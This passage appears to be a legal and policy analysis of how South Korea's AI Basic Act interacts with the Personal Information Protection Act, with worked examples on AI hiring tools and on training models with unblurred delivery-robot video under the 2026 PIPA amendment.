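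The PIPC's authority over personal data in AI systems is also statutory, so "de facto" understates its role. According to the PIPC's announcement, the August 2026 amendment adds a legal basis specifically for AI development to PIPA. But the commission has no authority over AI that endangers people without using their data, such as a system that gets the chlorine level in a city's drinking water wrong.

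Article 5 of the Act covers its relationship to other statutes, according to the official translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). But *Personal Information Protection Governance in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a Korean journal article, finds that the Act has no express provisions on protecting personal data and that its relationship to PIPA is unclear. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out its relationship to the General Data Protection Regulation.

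Under its Article 6, PIPA governs the processing of personal data unless another statute provides otherwise (Prighter's *Article 6 Relationship to Other Statutes*). If the AI Basic Act has no express rules on personal data, it probably does not displace PIPA. The law firm Kim & Chang also writes in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) that the Act relies on PIPA for personal information. Satisfying MSIT is therefore not by itself a defence for a company if the PIPC finds that it trained a model on unlawfully obtained records.

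Compliance with PIPA is less certain to help a company under the Act. The decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sectors' laws. Park lists no such exemption for companies that comply with PIPA, so a provider may have to document its handling of training data once for each regulator. Impact assessments raise the same problem. The Act has one for fundamental rights and PIPA has one for privacy, and it is unclear how far one can replace the other.

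Ko was still chair while MSIT was drafting the decree. The Future of Privacy Forum reports statements that he and the PIPC made in that period, but these concern PIPA rather than the Act. Ko told a regulatory news outlet that reforms to help AI development could include changes to the legitimate interests basis. The PIPC's January 2025 plans included the proposal on original data, on-site inspections of AI agents, and a review of how AI services for legal work and human resources use personal data. The commission also supported a bill, in force since April 2025, that requires foreign companies with a Korean business unit to appoint that unit as their representative.

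The PIPC went on extending its own supervision of AI while MSIT worked out the details of the AI Basic Act. None of this shows whether Ko thought MSIT was the right regulator or wanted the Act to give the PIPC a formal role. His preference for principles over detailed rules is compatible with either view.

### A worked example: an AI hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications and rejects the weakest before any recruiter sees them. A retailer with annual revenue of 1 trillion won buys it, and the tool rejects an applicant who thinks she was well qualified.

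The tool falls under the Act's list of high-impact uses, which includes judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". According to Park, MSIT's guideline narrows this to fully automated hiring, so a tool that only ranks candidates for a recruiter would not count as high-impact. Similarly, a 2023 amendment to PIPA gave people special rights over automated decisions, but only those that a fully automated system makes.

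| | AI Basic Act, as MSIT interprets it | PIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The software company and any reseller | The retailer |
| Whom they mainly protect | The retailer, as the tool's "user" | The applicant |
| Notice | The user learns in advance that the product relies on AI | The retailer discloses its criteria and procedures for automated decisions |
| Explanation | A plan to explain results and main criteria, as far as technically feasible | An explanation if the applicant asks for one |
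| Human review | Human oversight of the system | A right to refuse the automated decision in some cases |
| Impact assessment | An effort to assess effects on fundamental rights | A privacy impact assessment, which the PIPC advises for large or sensitive datasets |
| Regulator | MSIT | PIPC |
| Maximum penalty | 30 million won | 3% of revenue, or 10% for serious or repeated violations since September 2026 |

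Oddly, the Act treats the retailer as the party in need of protection. It defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. It also has a category for businesses that provide products or services "by use of" somebody else's AI, which many readers took to mean companies like the retailer. MSIT worried about burdening every industry and decided that the category covers businesses that supply AI to others, not those that use it in their own work. That made the retailer a user and the applicant an "affected person", a term the Act uses mainly in connection with the voluntary impact assessment. Under the EU's law, the retailer would have duties that protect the applicant.

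Park objects that environmental law protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, not just its buyers, and that a retailer can protect itself through its contract with the vendor. This seems right, at least for hiring, because a retailer can negotiate, test the tool and switch suppliers, while a job applicant can't.

MSIT's position is softer in practice, since its guideline recommends that vendors consider affected people when they design their protections. Before the guidelines were final, Kim & Chang listed explanations to affected individuals among the possible duties for high-impact AI. The article on high-impact duties requires an explanation plan but does not specify who should receive the explanation. Park also thinks a court could reject MSIT's reading, because guidelines do not bind judges and the phrase "AI use business operator" most naturally describes a business that uses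 AI. If a court agreed with him, the retailer would have duties under both laws.

As MSIT applies the Act today, the two laws overlap only partly in this example. The vendor answers to MSIT for the tool, and the retailer answers to the PIPC for what happens to the applicant's data. PIPA also covers the vendor if it handles the applications on its own servers or uses them for training.

The applicant's position is weaker than it appears in the table. If the retailer has a recruiter make the final decision, the high-impact duties and PIPA's rights over automated decisions no longer apply. She still has PIPA's ordinary protections, but these do not entitle her to an explanation of why she was rejected. Her protection therefore depends largely on how much a recruiter must do before a decision stops being fully automated. A recruiter who approves 500 rejections in ten minutes is hardly reviewing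 them, and MSIT and the PIPC could disagree about whether those decisions are still fully automated.

MSIT published a draft amendment to the decree in May 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the draft would add job seekers to the "AI-vulnerable" groups, whose characteristics an impact assessment must reflect. MSIT proposed this because such groups have less access to expensive, powerful AI services, not because an AI system might unfairly reject them.

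Penalties are much higher under PIPA than under the Act. Three per cent of the retailer's revenue is 30 billion won, a thousand times the Act's maximum, and 10% is 100 billion won. The PIPC leaves out revenue unrelated to the violation, but Kim & Chang point out that the company has to prove which revenue that is. These ceilings are for serious violations. For minor ones the PIPC imposes administrative fines with a fixed maximum, so an employer that was merely slow to explain a decision would presumably pay far less. Song told Money Today in August 2026 that companies that invest in prevention may have their penalties cut by up to 40%. Even so, a company with limited time to prepare would do well to start with PIPA.

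### Industry, civil society and the scholars

Companies' recorded complaints are mostly about uncertainty and the number of regulators, and less about PIPA. At a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, industry speakers asked for a grace period of two to three years and criticised the rules on high-impact AI, watermarks and MSIT's investigative powers. They also warned that the Fair Trade Commission's platform rules could hold back AI (Asia Business Daily, *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*). The investigative powers had already drawn objections in the legislature's judiciary committee in December 2024 (Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*). Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026) that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation" and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example.

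The government shares some of these worries. Its AI Action Plan of February 2026 acknowledges that the Act's regulatory provisions are unclear, and warns that AI bills from individual ministries could conflict with or duplicate existing law.

Civil society groups think the Act requires too little. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had campaigned for an EU-style law that banned some uses of AI. The day after the Act took effect, they said in a statement that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, largely agreed. In September 2025 it urged caution about postponing the rules, and in December it called for a decree that better protected human dignity.

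The hiring example supports these critics on the main point, because the rejected applicant gets most of her rights from PIPA. PIPA lets her ask about her own case, but it is not an adequate substitute for the Act because it was not written to make a vendor test whether its model works reliably before selling it. The Act requires that kind of risk management. The applicant benefits if the vendor does it well, but she has little standing to complain if the vendor does not.

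Park blames MSIT for much of this. He argues that the ministry chose a single law for all sectors to extend its authority while agencies competed for control of AI, and that its background in telecommunications regulation led it to think in terms of "users". His evidence for the motive is limited because it rests partly on his own involvement and on informal remarks by officials, and he concedes that public pressure to act quickly also played a part. His point about users is stronger because the word appears throughout the Act's duties.

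Legal scholars have mostly called for cooperation. Hong Jong-hyun (2025), in a study of how the Act relates to PIPA, warned that the two bodies of law could conflict or overlap and wanted the responsible agencies to share knowledge and experience. *Personal Information Protection Governance* proposes that the Act define its relationship to PIPA, that legislators clarify how the two impact assessments apply together, and that the National AI Committee and the PIPC formalize their cooperation.

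The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the presidential AI committee should set national strategy but leave regulation to the ministries that know each sector. The health ministry would regulate medical AI, and the transport ministry would regulate self-driving cars. This makes sense for those products but does not resolve privacy, because the PIPC covers all sectors and both hospitals and car companies would still have to deal with it.

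### Coordination in 2026

That same presidential committee is the main coordinating body. In September 2025 a presidential decree renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee and gave it the task of coordinating AI policy and projects between ministries, according to Shin & Kim. An agency that receives a recommendation from the committee to change a law must draw up a plan for doing so, according to ITIF.

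A council of chief AI officers sits below it, which the AI Action Plan describes as a meeting of vice-ministerial officials under the President's senior secretary for AI. Lee Hae-min, who had worked on the Act as a legislator, took that post in September 2026 and chaired her first session on 2 October. She said that barriers between ministries slow good policies and that the council had now opened to agencies of vice-ministerial rank, as 박 reported in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (2026).

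On 6 November the committee adopted a framework that gives the Basic Act priority in all future AI legislation (박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said ministries should follow a common direction centred on the Act whenever they write or amend laws. This may cause friction with PIPA, whose Article 6 requires any new law on personal data to fit PIPA's purpose and principles. A future bill on training data would have to satisfy both the framework and PIPA. If they conflict, PIPA should have the stronger claim because its requirement is statutory and the framework is only a committee decision, but the committee has the President's backing.

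The PIPC has also been working with other ministries. According to 방 (2026), in *개보위 "AI 유연 적용 규율로 전환"...'3차 개인정보 기본계획' 발표*, it presented its plan for 2027 to 2029 to the economic ministers as a joint item on 3 July 2026, and the plan includes more flexible rules for AI and a permanent system for preventing AI risks.

According to Kim & Chang, the PIPC and MSIT already tend to investigate at the same time when a company suffers a data breach. They could easily do the same over a faulty AI product once the grace period ends.

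MSIT is preparing to amend the Act. Under the Action Plan, it must make the Act protect the "affected person" rather than the "user", and divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and businesses that use AI. The ministry has set up a task force and opened a forum for industry, academics and civil society (MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*). If the amendment gives employers duties towards the people their software rejects, it will answer the critics' main complaint. It will also create much more of the overlap that companies fear, because the retailer would then owe the same applicant an explanation under two laws, each with a different regulator.

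## The 2026 amendment on using personal data to develop AI

MSIT is still preparing its changes to the AI Basic Act, but the National Assembly passed an amendment to PIPA on 20 August 2026. The amendment will let companies train AI on original data, including faces and voices, if the PIPC approves. The PIPC proposed it under Ko to address an obstacle that his guidance could not remove. Because of purpose limitation, a company that wanted to reuse data for AI had to pseudonymise them or ask everyone for consent again, and neither works well for video and voice.

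### From Ko's proposal to the statute

On 15 November 2024 the PIPC announced that it would seek changes to PIPA to let developers of "socially essential" AI use personal data more flexibly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission "Flexible Use of Personal Data... Promoting Legal Revisions*. Ko repeated the promise on 3 January 2025, saying the PIPC would "open the way" for "socially necessary AI development" with appropriate safeguards (Asia Business Daily's *[New Year's Address] Goh Hak-su, Chairperson of the Personal Information Protection Commission*).

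The PIPC gave the details on 13 January in its work plan for 2025, which Shin & Kim summarise. The plan proposed letting developers use original data, with the PIPC's approval, where pseudonymised data alone were inadequate for research. It separately proposed broadening the grounds on which AI developers may collect and use personal data, by taking account of their legitimate interests and of the public interest.

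Ko told Wooyoung Lee (2025), in *South Korean privacy watchdog proposes legal reforms to facilitate AI data use*, that he wanted to refine a term that had acted as a barrier and to add a legal basis for AI services that could benefit the public. The term was probably "clearly" in the legitimate interests test.

On 31 January 2025, Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party introduced a bill based on the proposal on original data, and Ko Dong-jin of the rival People Power Party introduced another on 13 March. Four civil society groups that opposed both bills described them as nearly identical. Ko Dong-jin's bill also reduced the PIPC's powers and companies' duties, and it allowed a shorter procedure for applications that resembled earlier ones. The groups wrote that the PIPC was known to have helped with this second bill, but they cited no evidence. It would be a little unusual for an agency to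 help reduce its own powers.

The National Policy Committee merged the bills on 14 May 2026, seven months after Ko left office. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the merged bill on 29 July, and the full Assembly passed it three weeks later. The government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*.

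Companies therefore cannot use the new route yet, and some of its rules are still in draft. The PIPC published a draft enforcement decree on 23 November and will take comments until 4 January 2027, as Newspim reported.

### What a company must show

The amendment adds Articles 28-12 to 28-15 to PIPA. They apply to data that a company has already collected lawfully and now wants to use for AI development, which includes improving an existing product. According to BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the company must meet all three of these requirements:

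1. Given the kind of data and their role in the project, it would be difficult to develop the AI with anonymised or pseudonymised data.
2. The company has safeguards that meet the standards in the decree, such as a secure processing environment or extra measures for cloud computing.
3. The project has an acceptable purpose, and the risk of unjustifiably harming the interests of the people concerned or of third parties is manifestly low.

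Only the third requirement offers alternatives, and only for the project's purpose, which may be to promote the public interest, protect the people concerned or third parties, or promote social benefit. The risk must be low whichever purpose the company chooses.

The PIPC's English press release puts "or" between two conditions, the difficulty of using pseudonymised data and the public interest. Requiring only one of them would make the law far looser. But the release is an unofficial translation, and the law firms agree in their summaries that a company must show both.

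A project that meets the requirements still needs approval from the PIPC, which can attach conditions. The PIPC also decides which of PIPA's ordinary rules to lift for the project, choosing from a list in Article 28-15 that includes the limits on reusing data, the duties to notify people, and the restrictions on sensitive data, identity numbers and video. The Judiciary Committee added wording to clarify that approval does not automatically lift all of these rules.

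Some applicants must also assess the risks and submit the results before the PIPC decides. The decree will specify which applicants must do this, taking into account whether the project uses sensitive data or identity numbers and how seriously it could affect people. BKL expects the assessment to cover discrimination and excessive identification as well as intrusions on privacy.

An approved company must state the purpose and type of use in its privacy policy. The PIPC must publish the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment.

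The PIPC plans to decide the first application of each kind within 30 days and later, similar ones within 15, according to ZDNet Korea. After approving an application, it must check compliance periodically. It must stop all processing under an approval if the company obtained the approval by deception, no longer meets the requirements or breaks a condition. It must also do so if the company fails to start within six months without good reason, or if the project clearly can no longer achieve its purpose.

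### Street video from a delivery robot

Suppose a company's delivery robots have lawfully filmed pavements for two years to find their way. Its engineers now want to use the unblurred video to train a model that predicts what pedestrians will do.

The company first has to explain why blurred video is inadequate. ZDNet Korea gives the usual argument for self-driving vehicles, that a model must learn from posture, small movements and how people stand in relation to the things around them. A blurred face also hides where someone is looking. The most convincing evidence would come from training one model on blurred video and another on the original, then comparing how often each misjudges a pedestrian. The company would find it harder to justify keeping number plates legible, and the PIPC could require it to blur them.

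As safeguards, the company might keep the video on a closed system and log everyone who opens it. Segye Ilbo reported that the draft decree would also require the company to name a responsible person and delete the video once it is no longer needed.

Faster deliveries would be a weak purpose. Avoiding collisions is much stronger because it protects pedestrians, who are third parties. To show that the risk is manifestly low, the company can argue that its model learns how people move and doesn't need to identify them. Whether the company must submit a risk assessment depends on the final decree, but a careful company would do one anyway because street video can show somebody entering a clinic or joining a protest.

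If the PIPC approves, the company updates its privacy policy and starts training within six months. It cannot use the video to study which shops people visit. BKL notes that new collection and sharing with third parties need separate legal analysis. The company could not rely on the approval alone to send out robots to film purely for training, or to buy another firm's video. The law therefore helps companies that already hold a lot of data much more than start-ups that hold none.

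Until now, such a developer has needed a regulatory sandbox. Delivery robot developers received permission to use original video through one as recently as 6 May 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*. A sandbox exemption lasts two years, or four at most. The new route has no expiry date, and a second robot company can use the first one's case to get a quicker decision. The PIPC also argued that exemptions under laws for promoting industry did not protect privacy well enough, and that the power to grant them belonged in privacy law.

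Sandboxes and the amendment are more alike for the people whose data is used. 권, a patent attorney, points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers whose data companies use in sandboxes never applied to take part. People whose data companies use under the amendment will not have applied either.

### What became of Ko's plan

The proposal on original data became law with some changes. The 2025 plan referred to research, whereas the amendment covers any AI development. But the amendment also requires a public or social purpose and a manifestly low risk, which is closer to Ko's speeches about "socially necessary" AI than to the plan's wording.

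The amendment does not include the broader legitimate interests ground, so a developer that trains on public web pages must still pass the existing test. The plan treated the public interest as a possible ground for AI developers in general, but the amendment makes it one of the purposes that can support an application.

The work plan also included new protections for individuals, such as a right to have deepfakes deleted and penalties for some uses of synthesised personal data. The August amendment gave developers what they had asked for but contains neither of these protections, which were left for another bill.

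Shin & Kim call the result a "de facto permission regime". Ko's commission had always relied on individual cases to explain its principles, so this outcome is less unexpected than it seems for a chair who preferred principles to detailed rules. The new procedure resembles a prior adequacy review, except that it is compulsory for anyone who wants the exception and it can lift a prohibition.

Song has kept the proposal and gone further in criticising consent. At her first news conference as chair, which Hwang covered for DigitalToday, she said that "locking up personal data is not a cure-all". She argued that requiring consent for everything leads to more formal procedures and makes consent less effective, and she suggested broader consent instead of case-by-case requests. She has a point about repeated prompts, but people who agree once to "AI development" know less about what will happen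 to their data than if they had agreed to a particular use. Broader consent could therefore make the problem worse unless the PIPC limits what it covers.

Song paired this with more emphasis on prevention and with the higher fines for serious or repeated violations. According to inews24, the PIPC's plan for 2027 to 2029 also combines wider use of personal data for AI training with regulation proportionate to risk and a one-stop system for compensating victims.

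She has also opened a much larger question than the one Ko's proposal addressed. On 30 July 2026 the PIPC set up a task force to reform the whole privacy framework, and it invited ideas from the public from 6 to 31 August. Besides consent fatigue, it described three problems:

- Researchers who share pseudonymised data with foreign partners face extra rules on transfers abroad.
- An AI agent that plans its own steps may need new consent each time it connects to another service.
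- Robots, drones and smart glasses collect data in ways that existing rules do not cover.

The August amendment adds an exception to a law that still relies mainly on consent. The PIPC planned to announce reforms by the end of 2026 that could change how much the law relies on consent.

### The objections

In April 2025, the four civil society groups sent the National Assembly an opinion on the two original bills. They argued that "AI technology development" and "performance improvement" were too vague to count as purposes and could cover almost anything. The enacted text still uses both ideas but also requires a public or social purpose. This only partly answers the criticism, because "social benefit" is broad too. BKL advises applicants to describe the public value of their technology, such as better security, easier access or lower social costs, and most companies could claim similar benefits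 for most products.

They also said the bills would permit practically unlimited use of original data. The enacted law does limit this use, since a company needs approval for the project, must show that altered data would not work and cannot freely pass the data on. But the law sets no maximum on the amount of data and does not exclude sensitive data or resident registration numbers.

The groups considered the proposed safeguards basic precautions that companies owed people anyway. The draft decree does not fully address this objection. It would require prior risk assessments and strict access controls for high-risk projects, as Segye Ilbo reported, but PIPA already required companies to appoint a privacy officer and destroy data they no longer needed.

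Their main example was Iruda, a chatbot that Scatter Lab had trained on poorly anonymised data and that revealed names, addresses and account numbers. The PIPC could refuse a similar project today because the risk would not be manifestly low. However, a secure training environment protects the data only during development. After release, people's privacy depends on what the model has memorised, so the PIPC would also need to impose conditions on testing and output.

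The complaint about remedies is stronger. The groups objected that people would receive no notice and no chance to correct or delete their data or stop the processing. The two law firms' lists of rules that the PIPC can waive include duties to notify people but not the rights to deletion or to stop processing, so these rights appear to survive. To use them, a pedestrian would have to find the robot company's privacy policy or the PIPC's notice herself, guess that she was in the video and ask for deletion, possibly after the training had finished. The amendment gives her no individual warning and no special way to opt out beforehand. It is unclear from the summaries whether a company that loses its approval must destroy a model it has already trained.

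The groups say the bills were unconstitutional because they violated the essence of the right to control one's own information, which the state may not do even for the public good. Prior approval and safeguards would help the government defend the law, but only the Constitutional Court could settle the question.

Finally, the groups did not trust the PIPC to decide on people's behalf. They accused it of interpreting personal data narrowly, tolerating the mass collection of behavioural data and acting like a ministry for industry. Privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min makes a related criticism in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, but does not accuse the PIPC of bias. Min argues that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies to the regulator, and asks who supervises the regulator.

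Approval by a regulator is better for the public than letting companies weigh the interests themselves, as a broader legitimate interests ground would have allowed. The duty to publish also lets journalists and civil society groups see who applied and what the PIPC considered. But published summaries may omit trade secrets and security details, and the amendment creates no independent body to review an approval. A company that disagrees with the PIPC can go to court, as SK Telecom did over its fine, but a pedestrian would first have to discover the approval and then persuade a judge that it affected her enough to give her standing.

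The faster route makes the PIPC's early decisions especially important, because if the commission accepts a weak claim of social benefit in the first case, later applicants can cite that case and expect an answer in half the time.
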